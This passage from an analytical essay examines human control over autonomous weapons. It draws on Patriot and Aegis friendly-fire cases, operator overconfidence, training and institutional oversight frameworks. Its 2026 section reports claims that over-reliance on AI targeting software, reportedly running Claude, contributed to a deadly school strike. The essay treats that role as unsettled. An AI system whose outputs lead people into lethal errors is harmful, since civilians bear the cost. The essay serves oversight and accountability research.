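Wood (2026), in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that people can have meaningful control even over a weapon that nobody supervises or can stop after launch. In this view, machines carry out processes that people have chosen and make no decisions of their own. People can narrow the possible results in advance through the weapon's hardware, the time and place of its use, and its rules for selecting targets. If users understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, Wood considers it an extension of their will. In his account, a person must set the "policy loop", the rules the weapon follows, but need not be in the "firing loop" that applies them.

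Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or tractors. A responsible user would keep it away from farmland, or send it at night when farmers are not working. The user could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires. At the base, also requiring a microphone to detect the sound of a drone's engine would probably have prevented a shot at the helicopter without narrowing the speed band.

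Wood argues that having a human approve every strike may mean less control if that person defers to software that recommends targets. The experiments on bad advice give this argument some support.

One objection to setting limits in advance is that the people who set them cannot foresee the target or the circumstances, which Boulanin and colleagues consider the core problem with autonomous weapons.

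Wood replies that nobody fully controls outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing may kill unseen civilians but still controls the grenade. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but the soldier is uncertain about one building for a few seconds, while the base commander is uncertain about 13 square kilometres for two hours. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with distance in space and time, but denies that distance alone can remove control.

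Wood's own test makes that hard to maintain. In one passage, a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the weapon but uses it negligently. In another, control requires a user who can reasonably foresee the outcome, which the blind shooter cannot do. If the first passage is right, a user can be extremely reckless and still have meaningful control, so requiring it gives civilians little protection. The second is more convincing, but it implies that a user loses control when the area is too large or the time too long to foresee the results.

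It also brings Wood close to Boulanin and colleagues, who require "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects. They still disagree about supervision, which Boulanin and colleagues consider necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. The helicopter example supports their view to some extent, because the commander's assumptions became wrong after the system was running. But an automatic feed from air traffic control could make the correction without a person watching a screen, by suspending fire as soon as a friendly aircraft came within 15 km.

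If no such feed or overseer is available, the commander can still authorise the weapon for twenty minutes at a time instead of two hours. This would cut the chance of a match with something harmless during each authorisation from 2.6 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Six authorisations in a row would carry the same total risk as a single two-hour one, unless the commander checked for new flights before signing each one.

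## Failures that happened with a human overseer present

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times, rules limited what the system could fire at, and people were in a position to stop it. The inquiries and later accounts show fairly precisely what those people saw, what they had learned in training and how long they had to act.

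### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Late on 22 March, as the Tornado began its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait, a Patriot crew saw the radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards them. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed both men in the Tornado.

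The inquiry board listed eight contributory factors. Sorted by where the fault lay, its main findings were:

| Source of the fault | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Machine | The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF equipment had also failed, probably through a power fault that set off no cockpit warning. |
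| Crew | They did not delay firing. If they had, the software would probably have relabelled the track as the Tornado's path changed. |
| Organisation | Training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used. The return route took no account of where the Patriots were. |

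Even the first machine fault was partly an organisational one, because the software correctly applied criteria that people had made too broad.

The American investigation was less critical of the crew. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failed transponder, concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered them inadequate.

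Sharkey attributes both Patriot shootdowns to the demand for a fast veto. That doesn't fit the Tornado shootdown well, because in the British account the crew themselves decided to fire. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, its version of consent mode, and a person confirmed the engagement. Time wasn't especially short either, since the crew had about a minute, roughly what the overseer has against the subsonic missile in the earlier example. The crew mainly lacked a reason to doubt the symbol, and a working link to headquarters might have given them one.

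### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had the launchers put on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

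About ten days after the first shootdown, radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and tracking the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only for the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, but found the F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

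The organisation had adopted an improvised safeguard in which the standby order, an instruction to get ready, also served as consent to fire. The machine produced a false track, and the director mistakenly gave the order without realising what it authorised. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but his objection is persuasive. A director who thought he had only readied the launchers could not have aborted the engagement until he realised that a missile was in the air.

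### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether one compares its mistakes with missile attacks or with aircraft sorties. Brookings cites a Defense Science Board task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of the war, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, though many of those flights probably never came near a battery.

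Hawley counts the same two aircraft among 11 engagements, so 18 per cent were mistakes. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, because it includes a US F-16 pilot's destruction of a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. This is the base-rate problem from the earlier "99 per cent accurate" example. A crew about to fire needs the second figure, though an army could quote the first as proof of reliability.

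The task force also found that Patriot's IFF performed poorly. The problem had come up in training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* blames how the Army bought software. The contractor worked from fixed requirements and did most of its testing with operators at the end, when changing the basic design would have cost too much. On this view, some of the causes of the shootdowns dated back to the 1980s, long before the crews began training.

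### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, units were instructed not to use automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. By 2002, according to CSET, automatic engagement had become the default in official guidance.

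According to CSET, the way the Navy staffs Aegis and trains its crews reflects a preference for human judgement. Several officers and enlisted sailors help identify each track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning, but it also tells them to assume a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and have no correct IFF reply. If a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed, as the Tornado's had, a sailor who follows that instruction could make the same mistake as the Patriot crew.

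### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. They shot it down about four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing all 290 people aboard. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing.

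*Machine Failing* gives two reasons to doubt that the error was purely human. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to subtract readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. An engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show whether altitude was rising or falling.

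The second reason is less certain. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. If this is what happened, the Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew would have believed the computer.

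The organisation was also at fault. Government auditors had found that earlier tests of Aegis were unrealistic, partly because crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the test threats. The official report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

An Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. In their final report in 2021, Iranian investigators wrote that the crew had moved their launcher and not realigned it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees and the airliner seemed to be coming from another direction. They also wrote that the operator had tried to reach the command centre, got no answer and fired without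 permission.

A human error therefore caused the machine to display a wrong bearing, and the operator then broke the rule that should have caught it. The organisational failures were the broken communication with the command centre and the decision to leave the airspace open to airliners. This account comes from the state responsible, so it deserves some caution, especially where it blames one crew.

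### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. That jet's crew ejected before the Gettysburg's missile reached it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

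The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, and the Navy later traced part of the problem to software that also affected other ships. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

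According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew mistakenly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, and observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The captain decided to fire. Investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had low situation awareness, and that his team was unable to help him regain it.

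*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists three organisational causes. The cruiser Gettysburg had trained too little with the carrier group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the habit of speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

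Stopping also took much longer than the twenty seconds in the earlier stop-button example. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a fairly quick order might have come too late for the second jet.

### What the comparison of Patriot and Aegis can show

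Because the two systems are so alike, CSET's comparison gives good reason to think that operators' trust in a machine depends on more than the machine itself. Several investigators also linked the Army crews' training to the accidents.

The comparison cannot show that the Navy's approach leads to fewer mistaken shots, because it rests on a handful of accidents and doesn't count how many aircraft each system tracked or how often crews held their fire. The Patriots also worked in different conditions in 2003, when the sky was crowded with friendly aircraft. Counting deaths instead of incidents would make the Navy's record much worse, because a single mistake by the Vincennes crew killed 290 people. Some of the evidence about the Navy's culture comes from the 1991 manual, which was published three years after that mistake and so cannot show how the crew had trained.

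According to Breaking Defense, investigators found that the Gettysburg's crew had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. CSET associates this fault with the Army, but the Gettysburg had the Navy's system and training. In a study published a month before the incident, CSET had warned that neither service's approach was fail-safe.

### Cases from 2026

Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service lists them as friendly-fire losses. On 4 December, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16, whose pilot ejected. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that US Central Command attributed this to "incorrect targeting" and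 was still investigating. These findings establish which side fired, but not what the operators saw or whether automation contributed, so neither case is yet evidence for or against human oversight.

The software involved in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 helped people plan attacks but did not fire, so this failure did not involve an autonomous weapon. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120 and reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

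According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

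The Pentagon's own findings might settle some of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that lawmakers called in July for the results. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

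If outdated intelligence was the main cause, Minab resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which planners relied on faulty maps. A person who approves a strike using the same data as the software is unlikely to notice that the data are wrong. The pace may also have mattered. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, although many teams can work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets long beforehand. But the school was a fixed target, so planners could have taken longer to check it.

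### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that failures like these are signs of a longer shift in the operator's role, from active control to passive supervision, as armed forces handed more tasks to machines. Alongside their catalogue of 28 air defence systems, they examined the two airliner shootdowns, the Patriot incidents and the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. They describe the operator's role now as "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have only one decision left to make, but has to understand everything the machine has just done to make it well.

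In their view, decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that such a role is acceptable. No government openly decided to lower the standard. But if diplomats assume existing air defences are under adequate human control, a treaty could end up approving the reduced role. This could happen with Horowitz and Scharre's method, which starts from the weapons people already accept.

Hawley's experience partly supports Bode and Watts. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody has clearly defined. According to Hawley, developers and commanders are confident they meet this requirement even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console.

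The restrictions placed on Patriot after the F/A-18 shootdown are harder to fit into Bode and Watts's argument. The US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific approval for each engagement. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. They increased human control but made it harder to defend against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for approval. Bode and Watts acknowledge that armed forces have made tactical changes, but say these have not led to a more fundamental reassessment of automation in air defence. That may be true, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence against an unspoken norm if a restriction this severe does not.

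They propose that the law require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to understand the situation, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions. The director in the F/A-18 case lacked that understanding of the system when he gave his order. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case lacked an understanding of the situation because their communications equipment had not arrived, and their training discouraged them from scrutinising the machine's decisions.

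A defender of these weapons could fairly object that these cases don't show how often oversight fails, because failures are recorded and successes mostly are not. Bode and Watts chose their cases because something had gone wrong. By December 2024, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in about 14 months, and a successful interception seldom leads to a 152-page investigation like the one into the Gettysburg. The objection is weaker against the claim that the operator's role has become too difficult, because a crew can intercept many real missiles without ever having to notice that a target has been mislabeled.

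Many near misses also go unrecorded. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991, and says that tests of later software still produced incidents like those of 2003. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. When an operator correctly stops a shot, there is no crash to investigate, so the public record lacks many of the cases in which human control worked. Armed forces could fill part of this gap by using their console logs to count the engagements that operators cancelled, and how many of those would have hit a friendly or civilian aircraft.

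## How institutions can support operators and their confidence

Operators would also learn from counts of cancelled engagements how often they had been right to step in. Without that feedback, they can go only by how sure they feel. How reliable that feeling is, and whether they act on it, depends a good deal on how the armed force trains crews, staffs consoles and treats people who hold fire.

### Three kinds of confidence

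An operator deciding whether to stop a shot needs some confidence in the machine, in their own reading of the screen, and in their superiors' willingness to back them if they hold fire. Each kind of confidence can be too low or too high.

| Confidence in | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | The operator blocks correct engagements | The operator lets mistaken shots go ahead |
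| Their own judgement | The operator sees the aircraft climbing but accepts the label "hostile" | The operator overrules a machine that is right |
| Their superiors' support | The operator notices the mistake but is afraid to act on it | The operator holds fire and is punished, and the rest of the crew learn not to |

Institutions therefore help operators by calibrating their confidence, not by simply raising it. Operators' confidence in their superiors is calibrated when it matches how often those superiors have backed people who held fire for good reasons. A captain can't raise that confidence with a speech if the last officer who held fire lost a promotion over it.

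Well-meant support can make operators' confidence less accurate. A short introductory course on AI might do harm, because people with a little knowledge deferred most in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. The West Point cadets trusted an adviser more when it was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but it also means that an institution can mislead well-trained people by overstating its tests. An expert told Puscas that engineers often highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses.

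### Measuring calibration

An instructor measures calibration by asking people how sure they are of each answer, grouping the answers by stated confidence, and counting how many in each group were correct. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) did this with 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, for example, that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

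When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time, and when they gave it a 10 per cent chance, it was true 32 per cent of the time. They were overconfident in both cases, but more so when they believed something was true, which is the more worrying error for a crew deciding whether a track is hostile. Of the officials, 96 per cent would have done better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

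These were quick answers to survey questions, so they show little about careful analysis. In earlier research cited by the study, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. But an operator with 13 seconds also has to rely on intuition, and the study argues that time pressure amplifies such biases.

Suppose that in a simulator an operator identifies 100 tracks as hostile, is "90 per cent sure" each time, and is right about 70 of them. The operator is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common measure of the damage is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the track was hostile and 0 if it wasn't:

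0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing and said "50 per cent" every time would also score 0.25, so the operator's overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of being right more often than not. Saying "70 per cent" would have lowered the score to 0.21.

The error matters most when it changes the decision to fire. Suppose commanders judge that shooting down a harmless aircraft is nine times as bad as failing to engage a hostile one. Firing is then justified when the track is at least nine times as likely to be hostile as harmless, which is a probability of at least 90 per cent. The operator believes that all 100 tracks meet this standard, but at a true rate of 70 per cent, they fall far short of it on average.

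Feedback should do more than teach the operator to say "70 per cent", because that leaves the same mistakes in place. The instructor needs to find out which judgements went wrong. The exercise records might show this:

| Evidence the operator had | Judged hostile, "90 per cent sure" | Really hostile | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and a second, independent source | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Radar only | 40 | 16 | 40% |
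| All tracks | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The operator's confidence was right when a track had a second source but badly wrong when it had only radar. The feedback should therefore lead the operator to look for another source for a radar-only track and hold fire while there is time. Holding fire on all 40 radar-only tracks would have prevented 24 mistaken shots and left 16 hostile tracks unengaged until somebody checked them. If shooting at one harmless aircraft is considered as bad as failing to engage nine hostile ones, holding fire is clearly worthwhile. The answer could be different for a ship that has no second layer of defence.

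Small exercises can show that an operator is overconfident, but not precisely by how much. An operator who is right in 14 of 20 judgements made with a stated confidence of 90 per cent is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated operator would get 14 or fewer right only about 1 per cent of the time. But the operator's true accuracy at that confidence level could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. The simulator also needs a realistic mix of tracks, because of the base-rate problem.

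*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Any navy could try training this short, though what officials learn at a desk may not carry over to decisions made under attack. The study also reports that most national security bureaucracies don't systematically collect the data needed to find and correct such biases.

### Training, staffing and rules

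After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the head of the US Army's air defence branch asked researchers to examine how crews worked with the system. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, one of the researchers, later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Another expert, interviewed by Puscas, calls such a system "fully autonomous by neglect".

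Realistic training therefore has to include the machine's failures. Operators should learn where it is weakest and how its behaviour changes between environments. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, describes training as essential for calibrating trust. It calls for a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual ones that force the crew back to older ways of working. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course of this general kind, which US Army researchers developed and validated to prepare less experienced Patriot crew members for complex firing decisions.

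The cadet experiment is the most relevant evidence that military education helps. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that it suggests training against automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also volunteers. According to Kahn and colleagues, 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey, and those may have been the more interested ones. Nobody has yet shown that such training makes crews stop more mistaken shots in action.

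Time in post matters because dangerous failures are rare. Suppose a seriously misleading track appears at a given console once every 18 months on average. An operator who stays for a year has about a 49 per cent chance of seeing one, and an operator who stays for three years about 86 per cent. Longer postings help, but in earlier research experienced pilots were the most prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had seen the automation work so often. Simulations can expose a newcomer within a week to failures that might not occur at the console for years.

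Turnover also has benefits. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how US aircraft carriers constantly lose trained people and take on new ones, so crews have to keep teaching and re-examining their procedures. People who move between ships also take lessons with them. This works when enough experienced people remain to do the teaching. A battery that replaces most of its crew just before a deployment would lose their experience without gaining these benefits.

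Crews also need to rotate within a watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, a task meant to resemble looking for submarines on radar. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Shorter turns at the console should help, but each handover takes attention away from the task. With two-minute handovers, changing operators every two hours takes up 24 minutes a day, while changing every half hour takes up 96. Having the old and new operators overlap would recover most of that time, but it requires more people.

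The same is true of limits on workload. In the earlier queueing example, an operator who is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time falls behind, so a commander who expects a raid needs a second operator already at the console. Someone also has to be free to look at the whole picture instead of the next track. Under JSP 936, projects "should" plan for the number of people a system needs, which makes this good practice but not compulsory.

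Clear rules of engagement save time because commanders make the hard judgements beforehand. Nobody can work out in 13 seconds whether a track is 90 per cent likely to be hostile, let alone decide how many missed missiles would be as bad as shooting down one airliner. Commanders can turn their judgements into conditions that an operator can see, such as "don't fire at a climbing track on radar alone". An enemy who learns the rule may exploit it, so commanders have to review it. They also have to make sure that everyone understands an order the same way, because a misunderstanding of "bring your launchers to ready" led to the loss of the F/A-18.

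A lawyer cannot advise an operator during an engagement that lasts seconds, so legal advice has to come earlier, when commanders write the rules for such engagements and when crews rehearse them. This advice can relieve an operator of the worry that firing, or holding fire, might be unlawful. But the lawyer has approved only the general rule, and an operator who takes that as approval of a particular shot is falsely confident.

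### Permission to hold fire

An operator's authority to stop the weapon should be set out in written orders. The orders should state whether the operator needs anyone's agreement, exactly what they may switch off, and what will protect the ship afterwards. An operator who doesn't know what will protect the ship will find it hard to use that authority during a raid.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found a good model of institutional support on the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so on seeing a danger. Officers may later criticise the sailor's judgement, but they don't punish an honest mistake. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted the aircraft in the air to bases ashore until they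 found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony on deck.

That ceremony probably did more than any written policy, because everyone on deck saw what happens to a person who stops operations. The treatment of Stanislav Petrov sent the opposite message. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when, as Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts, a satellite system reported an American missile launch. He correctly judged it a false alarm, but later recalled being reprimanded for not keeping the log up to date that night.

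Operators in veto mode need this protection most. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An operator in veto mode would therefore be blamed less for letting a mistaken shot go ahead than for pressing a button to stop a correct one and exposing the ship. In consent mode, the bias has the opposite effect, because firing is the action. A navy that moves from consent to veto mode therefore changes which mistake its operators fear, perhaps without noticing.

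Protection for operators who hesitate in good faith can't cover someone who was asleep or who ignored clear evidence of an attack. Investigators have to distinguish these cases, and knowing the outcome makes that harder. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) showed that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. A navy could reduce this bias by replaying the recorded tracks to several other crews who don't know what happened. If many of those crews also hold fire, the original operator's hesitation was reasonable, even if a missile then hit the ship.

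### Carrier flight decks and normal accidents

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts belonged to a group of researchers who studied why some organisations, which they called *high-reliability organisations*, do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Besides flight decks, the group studied air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They found that people in these organisations train constantly, check each other's work and pay close attention to small failures. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows most. A flight deck has a strict hierarchy, but when many aircraft are landing, a junior specialist's warning can override it.

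The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in certain systems, some small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, whatever the organisation does. These systems have *complex interactions*, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that there is little chance to stop and recover. Extra safeguards may even make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact, as the standby arrangement did in the loss of the F/A-18.

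Perrow also doubted that an organisation could meet two conflicting needs of such work. Tight coupling requires strict central procedures, because there is no time to improvise, but complex interactions require people on the spot who can use their judgement. Flight deck crews are a partial counterexample, since they switch between the two. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

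A missile-defence crew can copy much of what carrier flight-deck crews do, but it lacks some of their advantages. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft many times a day and see at once whether they did it well. A missile crew may go months without firing, and if it wrongly labels a track and doesn't fire, it may never find out. A flight deck also has more room for error than it seems to, because a pilot who is badly lined up can usually go around and try again, whereas a missile crew can't undo a strike on an airliner.

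A navy can supply some of the missing practice and feedback with simulators and replays. Perrow's theory suggests also changing the system by having fewer automatic modes, keeping civilian aircraft away, and using consent mode wherever there is time. Training only helps people cope with tight coupling and interactions, whereas these changes remove interactions or loosen the coupling, though a supersonic missile leaves little slack.

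The two theories are partly compatible. If good organisation halved a crew's rate of mistaken shots from one in 1,000 engagements to one in 2,000, the chance of at least one mistaken shot over 1,000 engagements would fall from about 63 per cent to 39 per cent. High-reliability researchers would expect such a large improvement, but an accident would still be quite likely, as Perrow would predict. CSET reached much the same conclusion about Patriot and Aegis.

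### Control spread across an organisation

If the operator can't exercise all the necessary control alone, other people have to share it. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces already work this way. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on a planned target can't see what it will hit. Other people have chosen and checked the target, estimated the harm to civilians and selected the weapon. Looking only at the pilot would suggest very little human control.

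NATO's targeting process has six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop targets, specialists match weapons to them, a commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. According to the preface to Williams and Scharre's NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, Mark Roorda's chapter shows how people decide legal, ethical and operational questions in each phase before anyone deploys a system.

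The process suits a planned strike better than a ship's defence. The ship's crew don't know which missile will come, so the early phases can only produce rules about types of target. Militaries are also under pressure to speed up the process for planned strikes. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by RUSI, a London defence institute, recommends changing procedures, culture and the delegation of authority to make targeting faster while keeping legal and ethical safeguards. If the stages take only minutes, the people carrying them out will have the same time pressure as the operator.

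Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum offer a broader scheme in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). Their framework for comprehensive human oversight has three layers, the technical system, the people working with it, and the institutions that govern both. Each layer needs some form of control before, during and after the weapon's use. Applied to a ship's gun, it might look like this:

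| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical system | Engineers test the software and set limits | The operator has a stop control, and faults trigger a shutdown | The system's logs show what it tracked and fired at |
| People and machine together | Instructors train and certify the crew | The operator watches the gun, and a colleague is free to challenge both | The crew compare their confidence with the results |
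| Governance | Lawyers review the weapon and commanders write the rules | The fleet commander can withdraw permission for automatic fire | An inquiry questions those involved and reports to parliament |

The framework is mainly useful for showing which cells are empty. A navy might have excellent testing and a thorough inquiry process but nobody who is free to challenge the operator. The middle column is the weakest for missile defence, because a fleet commander can withdraw permission before the next raid but is very unlikely to manage it before the next missile.

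Australia presented a national scheme of this kind, called the "System of Control", to the CCW in 2019. It covers a weapon's whole life, from legal rules and design, through testing, training and orders, to evaluation after use. *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) links the idea to the country's legal reviews of new weapons, which are meant to ensure that forces operate the weapons within acceptable systems of control.

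The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) requires one identifiable Accountable Officer to answer for an AI system at each stage of its life. That officer must choose a suitable form of human control, such as having a person in or on the loop, and ensure that users have training and support. Officers can delegate their authority but not their accountability. Before the system passes to a new Accountable Officer, the current one must document and explain the system's risks and limitations.

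Britain's JSP 936 (version 1.1, November 2024) requires each main part of the Ministry of Defence to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each part's executive board also sends the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement of assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. Projects with the most serious ethical risks need that official's approval or, in exceptional cases, a minister's. For every agreed use, the people in charge must set out where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible.

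The cover note to the directive calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025) reported that every major organisation in the ministry had appointed its senior officer by late 2025. Among outside critics who want more, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces put AI into practice in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Overton (2026) criticises the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. That criticism also bears on calibration, because people who never learn the results of their decisions can't tell how good those decisions were.

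### When everybody has a part and nobody has control

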